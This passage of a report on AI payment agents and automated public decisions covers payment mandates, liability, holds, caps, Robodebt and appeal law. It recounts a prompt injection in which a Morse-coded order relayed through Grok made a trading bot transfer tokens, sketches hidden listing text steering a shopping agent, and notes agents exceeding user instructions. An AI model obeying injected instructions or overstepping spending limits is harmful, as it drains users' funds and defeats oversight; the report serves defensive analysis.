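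The second case involved deception. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, an X user reportedly asked Grok in May to translate a Morse code message and pass it to Bankrbot, an automated trading bot. The message contained an order to transfer three billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, and Bankrbot carried it out. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The recipient reportedly sold them soon after, and linked funds were later returned or converted.

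Bankrbot appears to have treated Grok's translation as Grok's own instruction, much as the messaging agent in Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment trusted its coordinator. A list of approved recipients would have stopped the transfer even if both systems had accepted the message as genuine. A limit on the number of payments would not have prevented either loss, because each took a single transfer.

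### What a signed mandate proves

Newer payment schemes are meant to record what the user agreed to. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies one that Google introduced for shopping agents. The scheme is built around mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers the purchase and a payment mandate covers the money.

If the user is present, the merchant signs the finished basket and the agent prepares both mandates. The user approves them on a screen run by ordinary software with no language model. Both mandates contain a fingerprint of the basket, so raising the price afterwards or attaching the approval to a different purchase would fail the checks.

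If the user will be away at the time of purchase, she approves limits in advance, such as a maximum price, a list of shops and an expiry date. The agent later signs the final mandates with its own key. The merchant checks the purchase against her limits, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment. AP2 requires ordinary code to do these checks, even if the merchant also uses an AI agent.

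The signatures do not cover what influenced the agent before it signed. Suppose the user allows up to £300 for a vacuum cleaner, and hidden text in a product listing persuades the agent to choose a poor one for £299. If her limits do not exclude that shop or model, the purchase will pass every check. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight of them high-risk in at least one kind of deployment. The researchers demonstrated attacks covering all eight on their own test system, because no complete public deployment existed. Their results show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed in real shops.

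Another gap can open between the mandate and the instruction that moves the money. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap for stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. In its example, a user lets an agent pay a coffee seller up to $25 by Friday. The agent asks her wallet to sign a permit that shows the right seller, amount and date. But Friday is only the deadline for submitting the permit. Once it is submitted, the right to take $25 does not expire, and anyone who steals the seller's key can send the money to any address.

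You et al. generated 2,130 signed objects of various kinds and ran attacks on them using the actual payment contracts' code, with a few substitutions. Of these objects, 1,680 allowed a transfer that the user's mandate forbade. Simulating the intended payment beforehand missed half of the 1,680, because a simulation shows only one of the actions a signature permits. In 265 of the 1,680 cases, the object got past both a check of the displayed details and a list of approved addresses.

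Their own checker, Closure, works out the full range of transfers that a signature could allow. It rejected all 1,680 unsafe objects and accepted the other 450, typically in 12 millionths of a second or less. The researchers wrote both the checker and the main set of attacks, but they also used an automated tool to generate more. Because they deliberately generated faulty objects, the proportion of unsafe ones can't be used to estimate how common they are in ordinary wallets.

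*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends putting fixed limits, including spending caps, approved recipients and time windows, as close to the wallet as possible. Judgements such as whether a seller is suitable need a different kind of control, with a person available for doubtful cases. The market access rule makes the same division between a broker's limits and its trading strategy.

A mandate does not reverse a payment, either. AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification does not cover how to resolve one. This will matter more if AP2 comes to support instant bank transfers and digital currencies, as planned, because these have no equivalent of a card chargeback.

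### Who bears the loss

Financial regulators have not settled who should pay when an agent exceeds its instructions. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned in December 2025 of new risks to retail customers, while NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing customer trials. In March 2026, the FCA said it would consider whether payment regulation needed to change to support agents. Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026) calls this a notable step beyond the FCA's usual approach of applying existing rules to new technology.

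The British government called the legal questions a priority in July, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026). The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that the Competition and Markets Authority has confirmed that existing consumer law applies to transactions by AI agents. Freshfields found no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. It suggests that regulators might split liability equally between the banks, as they do for fraud, which could be expensive for the banks because agents can authorise many payments quickly.

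In the United States, the market access rule covers a broker's orders even if an AI model generates them. Protection for bank customers is less clear. Federal rules on electronic transfers generally do not treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer had given account access to the person who made it, unless the customer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. It is uncertain how this applies to software, and *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections "murky".

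CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that major American banks have already found unvetted agents using customers' accounts, often with passwords the customers had supplied. Some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026). Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that, from 24 November, Wells Fargo's terms make customers responsible for what their agents do, including mistakes. American Express, by contrast, introduced protection in April for purchases made through agents.

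Banks can reasonably complain that they may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes. A signed mandate would help with that. But if customers bear every loss, banks have less reason to build the holds and caps that customers cannot build themselves.

The agent's provider could also compensate the user. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. They propose that a provider deposit money in an automated escrow and promise, for example, that its agent will pay only approved merchants. If a verifier checks the agent's records and finds that the agent broke the promise, the escrow pays the user a fixed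 sum.

In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The detection rate rose to 79.8%, with about 7% false positives, when the agents' software recorded permissions and actions in a more structured form. The payout might be much smaller than the loss, and the original recipient still keeps the money.

### Where a hold or a cap is worth its cost

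Holds and caps remove some of the benefit of instant payment. The financial cost can be tiny. If the benefits agency holds a £10 million payment round for four hours and could earn 5% a year on the money, the interest comes to about £230, and the agency may even keep it because the money is still in its account. The main harm is to people who needed the money sooner.

The worked example gives a rough test. The four-hour hold saves up to £200,000 per episode, or £400,000 a year if there are two episodes and the agency would recover none of the money. An agent making 100 payments an hour around the clock makes 876,000 a year. The hold is therefore worthwhile if the delay costs the average recipient less than about 46p. Rent that the agency sends four days early easily passes this test, but an emergency payment for tonight's food does not. The agency should treat them differently:

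| Payment | Hold | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Regular rent to a verified account | a few hours, with the payment starting early | per payment, plus a running total |
| First payment to a new account | longer, until someone confirms the account | low at first |
| Emergency support | none | low, with a daily total |
| Card purchase by a shopping agent | usually unnecessary | the maximum price in the mandate |
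| Cryptocurrency transfer to a new address | yes, before the wallet signs | low, in ordinary currency |
| Share trade | none, because the price would move | order size and total exposure |

Selective holds already exist in instant payment systems. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Most customers still get their transfers in seconds.

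Caps are more widely useful because they do not delay ordinary payments, but they still block unusual legitimate ones. A tenant who wins an appeal may be owed £12,000 in arrears when the agent's limit is £500. The agency should send that payment to a caseworker, because raising the agent's limit would increase the possible loss on every other claim. It also should not let the agent split the arrears into 24 payments of £500.

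A trading limit that blocks every order can be dangerous. If it trips while a firm holds billions in unwanted shares, the firm cannot sell them, and its losses may grow as prices move. The limit should block orders that increase the firm's exposure but let a person approve orders that reduce it.

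## Correcting automated decisions made with public authority

Caps and holds limit how much the benefits agency pays out by mistake. They don't help a tenant when the agency wrongly refuses her claim or demands money she doesn't owe. Suppose the agent reads a tenant's monthly payslip as a weekly one and concludes that she earns more than four times her real income. The agency then demands that she repay a year of housing support, £2,400.

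A customer who distrusts a bank's AI can move to another bank, but the tenant can't claim housing support from another state. The demand also has legal force. The agency can take the money out of her future payments or send debt collectors, and she has to pay until somebody with authority cancels the debt. Correcting the income figure takes seconds, but it won't return her home if she has already lost it over unpaid rent. A taxi driver whose licence a council wrongly withdraws is in a similar position, because the customers have gone elsewhere by the time the council returns it.

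Official inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands have examined what happens when a government makes such mistakes on a large scale. Both concern older kinds of automation, not modern AI.

### Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA. Software compared the income people declared each fortnight with the tax office's annual figure. If the two disagreed and the person didn't supply better evidence, the department used income averaging, which spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights.

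A woman who claimed benefits from July to December while earning nothing, then worked for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, would have earned A$26,000 for the tax year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Robodebt's income averaging would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she had truthfully declared nothing, and turn some or all of her benefits into a debt. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that the method assumed stable earnings all year. The method worked especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

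*Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million, or roughly A$2,000 each. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public was already criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016. The government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. SBS notes that the Federal Court found the method unlawful that year. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based even partly on averaging to zero. The New Daily (2023) puts the settlement at A$1.2 billion.

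A stop rule would probably have limited the harm most. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that a tribunal ruled against income averaging in many individual cases while the scheme continued. A rule that paused all new averaged debts after, for example, five such decisions could have ended the scheme years earlier.

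A smaller first stage would have helped only if staff had compared the averaged debts with people's payslips, because a trial judged by the dollars recovered would have looked like a success. A clear statement of reasons, such as "we have assumed that you earned A$1,000 in each of these fortnights", would have let many people spot the error themselves.

Suspending collection during an appeal would have protected those who appealed. But some people couldn't even answer the department's letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. To protect them, the department would have had to prove each debt before collecting anything.

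### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office stopped parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over very small mistakes. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

Software was only part of the cause. A risk-scoring program helped choose which applications officials examined, but people wrote, applied and defended the repayment rule. NL Times (2020) reports that the tax office treated dual nationality as suspicious and stopped allowances without giving reasons. A parliamentary committee found that even judges had a role (Dutch News, *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, 2020).

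Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one couple whom the tax office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. They fell behind, their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. Counts of the children removed from affected families range from more than 1,600 to 3,104, and neither figure shows how many removals the debts caused. Of 722 families that had asked for help, 30 had won more visiting rights by early 2024 and 23 had their children back home. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a later inquiry, told parliament that in some cases the harm could not be repaired.

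Suspending the debt would have helped that couple most, because the monthly demands and the fines caused much of the harm. Being given reasons would also have helped, since a parent can't correct a form without knowing which one she filled in wrongly. But if the court that finally hears the appeal accepts the same harsh rule, suspension only delays payment.

A stop rule based on an error count might never have stopped the Dutch scheme. Officials intended families to repay the full amount for a small mistake, so they wouldn't have counted that as an error. Starting with a small first stage might not have helped either, for the same reason. Somebody would have had to look at what happened to the families and treat their ruin as a failure, even where the tax office had followed its own rules.

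### From notice to repayment

To properly correct the £2,400 demand, the agency has to start before the tenant complains. It sends her a notice stating the amount, the date collection would begin and how to object. It also writes and telephones, because a notice that reaches only an online account she never opens is of little use.

The notice gives reasons she can check: "Your payslip of 31 March shows £1,500. We treated this as one week's pay." She needs to know which fact the agency got wrong, which rule it applied and what evidence it used, so an explanation of how language models work would be useless to her.

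Once she objects, the agency suspends the demand. It makes no deductions, adds no charges and tells any debt collector to stop. Suspending a debt costs very little. Even if the agency turns out to be right, waiting two months for £2,400 costs it about £20 in interest at 5% a year. Both Robodebt and the Dutch scheme collected debts, so both governments could have afforded to wait.

Continuing a benefit that the agency wants to stop is more expensive. Suppose 1,000 tenants appeal against losing £200 a month, and the agency keeps paying them during the two months each review takes. If the agency was right about 700 of them, it pays those tenants £280,000 that it didn't owe. If it later recovers half, the policy costs £140,000, or about £470 for each of the 300 tenants it protects. That cost is reasonable where the alternative could be eviction, but it isn't negligible, and it rises with each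 month the reviews are delayed.

Long before AI, courts and legislatures had to decide whether a government decision should take effect before a challenge to it is heard. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off someone's welfare payments, though six years later it declined to require one before disability benefits were cut off. In German administrative law, an objection normally suspends a decision, with exceptions that include tax demands. Some decisions should take effect immediately, such as a council's order to close a restaurant that is poisoning its customers. Suspending a refusal doesn't help a first-time claimant, because she has no existing payments to continue. She may need a provisional payment instead.

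A caseworker who took no part in the decision then reconsiders it. The caseworker needs the original payslip, enough time to read it and the power to overturn the demand without asking the team that runs the agent. If the demand is wrong, the agency cancels it, repays anything it has collected along with charges and interest, and corrects every copy of the record. If the agency told the local tax office that the tenant earned £1,500 a week, that office may be about to send her a demand too.

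### Why individual appeals leave most errors standing

The tenant now has her money back, but the agent may have misread thousands of other payslips in the same way. If N people receive a wrong decision, a share a of them appeal and a share s of those appeals succeed, then

wrong decisions left standing = N × (1 − a × s)

If an automated system makes 50,000 wrong decisions and people appeal 10% of them, 45,000 stand even if every appeal succeeds. If a fifth of the appeals fail, 46,000 stand. Better reviewers could therefore correct at most 1,000 more decisions, because the other 45,000 never reach them.

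People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. They tend to have understood the letter, kept their payslips and had the energy for a dispute. The people who couldn't answer Robodebt's letters were often those least able to bear the debt.

Wrong decisions accumulate while an appeal is pending. If a faulty version makes 2,000 wrong decisions a month and the first appeal takes six months, the agency makes 12,000 wrong decisions before any appeal body rules on the fault. An agency can also concede each appeal and keep using the faulty rule, which costs less in the short run than reopening every affected decision.

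So each successful appeal should start a search for everyone else affected by the same fault. In the tenant's case, an engineer finds in the audit log that the agent misread a payslip layout that doesn't state the pay period. The log shows 3,200 claims with that layout since the faulty release. The agency suspends collection on all of them, recalculates the incomes and has caseworkers check a sample of the results. It then cancels the wrong demands and repays the money without asking anyone to apply.

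The search may have been too narrow, because other layouts could cause the same mistake. The agency can look for the symptom as well as the cause, for example by listing every claimant whose assessed income more than tripled in a month. It can also check a random sample of the remaining 46,800 claims. If it checks 300 and none has the fault, it can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than 1% of the rest. But 1% of 46,800 is 468 households, so the agency should announce the fault publicly and accept late appeals.

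A search depends on old records. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but that minimum would be far too short for debts like Robodebt's, some of which concerned benefits from five years before the scheme began.

Australia's decision to cancel every debt based on averaging shows that a government can reverse a systematic error for a whole group without making each person prove it. A government can calculate refunds with the same formula it used to take the money, but consequential harm, such as illness or the loss of a home, is much harder to put right this way because it differs from person to person. The Royal Commission thought a compensation scheme would be too complex to set up, according to SBS.

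### What the law now requires

None of the main American, European or British rules on AI and automated decisions makes an appeal suspend the decision, although other laws may do so:

| Rules | When they apply | What an affected person may get | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | federal agencies had to comply by 3 April 2026 | human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | it creates no rights for the public |
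| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | from 2 December 2027 for benefits decisions | an explanation of the AI's role and of the decision's main elements | the right to an explanation doesn't include a new decision |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | since 5 February 2026 | information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | it covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement |

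*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. It presumes that AI is high-impact if it decides eligibility for federal benefits, looks for benefit fraud or sets penalties. Having a person sign off the decision doesn't exempt the system. Agencies must test high-impact AI, assess its effects, monitor it and, where practicable, give it a fail-safe. If a system doesn't comply, they must safely stop using it.

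The memorandum has wide exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and small, short pilots are exempt. The definition of AI also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging was such a rule, so the memorandum probably wouldn't cover an American copy. An agency that wants to protect claimants should apply the same safeguards to rule-based systems, even spreadsheet formulas, as it does to language models.

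FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how agencies had responded by April 2026. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact systems in use, and had retired four others or returned them to development. The Department of Energy reclassified two general office assistants as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The new classification may well be correct, but it shows that whether the requirements apply depends heavily on an agency's own label. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two high-impact uses.

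The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had not published an updated list. DHS currently uses Mobile Fortify, an AI app that lets officers photograph a person and confirm their identity by biometric matching against a database. FedScoop describes missing public information about safeguards but does not report a particular wrongful match. The app is a hard case for any appeal process because, if a false match led officers to detain someone, a successful appeal a month later could correct the record but not undo the detention. Officers would need to check other evidence of identity before acting on the match.

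Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people who oversee high-risk systems in the EU will have to be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system. *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, adds that organisations must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in use before the main deadline into compliance, unless they change the design significantly before then.

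The right to an explanation formally applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, because the European Commission's *Article 86* places it outside the chapter that legislators postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply until December 2027. A claimant who asks for an explanation before then will probably have to rely on older data protection law. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that people cannot challenge wrong decisions without knowing why an organisation made them.

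The July amendments may help with finding affected people. They let organisations that use AI process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can exclude certain groups from public services. An agency can't easily tell whether a fault mainly affected one ethnic group if it isn't allowed to look at ethnicity. The amendments allow agencies to check this but don't require them to.

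Britain loosened its rules in February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law moved from a general ban on significant automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, to permission with safeguards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* keeps tighter limits where a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, so a housing claim that mentions a disability may need more than the four basic safeguards. The Act also lets ministers add safeguards by regulation, and they could presumably use that power to require suspension.

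Those four safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. If a caseworker really considers each refusal, the tenant loses them, although LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on London's public services, notes that other review and transparency duties often remain. A decision still counts as solely automated if the caseworker only clicks "approve". An agency that gives its staff 90 seconds per claim might therefore be making automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires.

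### Human review as a safeguard and as an excuse

All three sets of rules rely on people to correct machines, with good reason. A caseworker can ask the tenant what the payslip means, learn that she was in hospital when the letter arrived, and notice that a cleaner is unlikely to earn £1,500 a week. Before Robodebt, Australian officials investigated mismatched incomes individually and could ask employers for payroll records. Automation removed much of that work, so officials lost a chance to catch the errors.

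But a reviewer who has to apply a bad rule will confirm its results. An official told to accept averaged income as proof would have upheld a Robodebt demand even after a careful review. The Dutch scheme had human officials and judges throughout. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist who says too many people see human oversight as a "panacea", and points out that reviewers often can't tell how a model reached its result. Approval fatigue makes their reviews even less reliable.

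Ben Green makes a stronger criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, and that the promise of oversight helps governments justify systems they should not be using. Oversight can also shift blame onto the reviewer. If a caseworker signs 300 refusals a day, an inquiry will find that signature on every wrong one, but the file won't name the managers who bought the agent and set the daily target.

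The American memorandum addresses this last problem by requiring a named official to read an independent reviewer's comments, then sign the impact assessment and accept the risk of the system as a whole. A benefits agency could keep that signature with the record of every decision the system makes, so that responsibility for a bad rule or an impossible workload stays with the person who approved it.

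The agency can measure whether its reviewers do any good. Suppose they uphold 1,000 demands, 200 of those tenants go on to a tribunal, and the tribunal cancels 120 of the demands. The 60% reversal rate probably overstates the reviewers' error rate, because tenants with strong cases are more likely to persist. But if the tribunal is right, the reviewers wrongly upheld at least 120 of the 1,000 demands. To estimate how many of the 800 unchallenged demands were also wrong, the agency would have to reopen a random sample of those cases and give them to someone who hasn't seen the first reviewer's answer.
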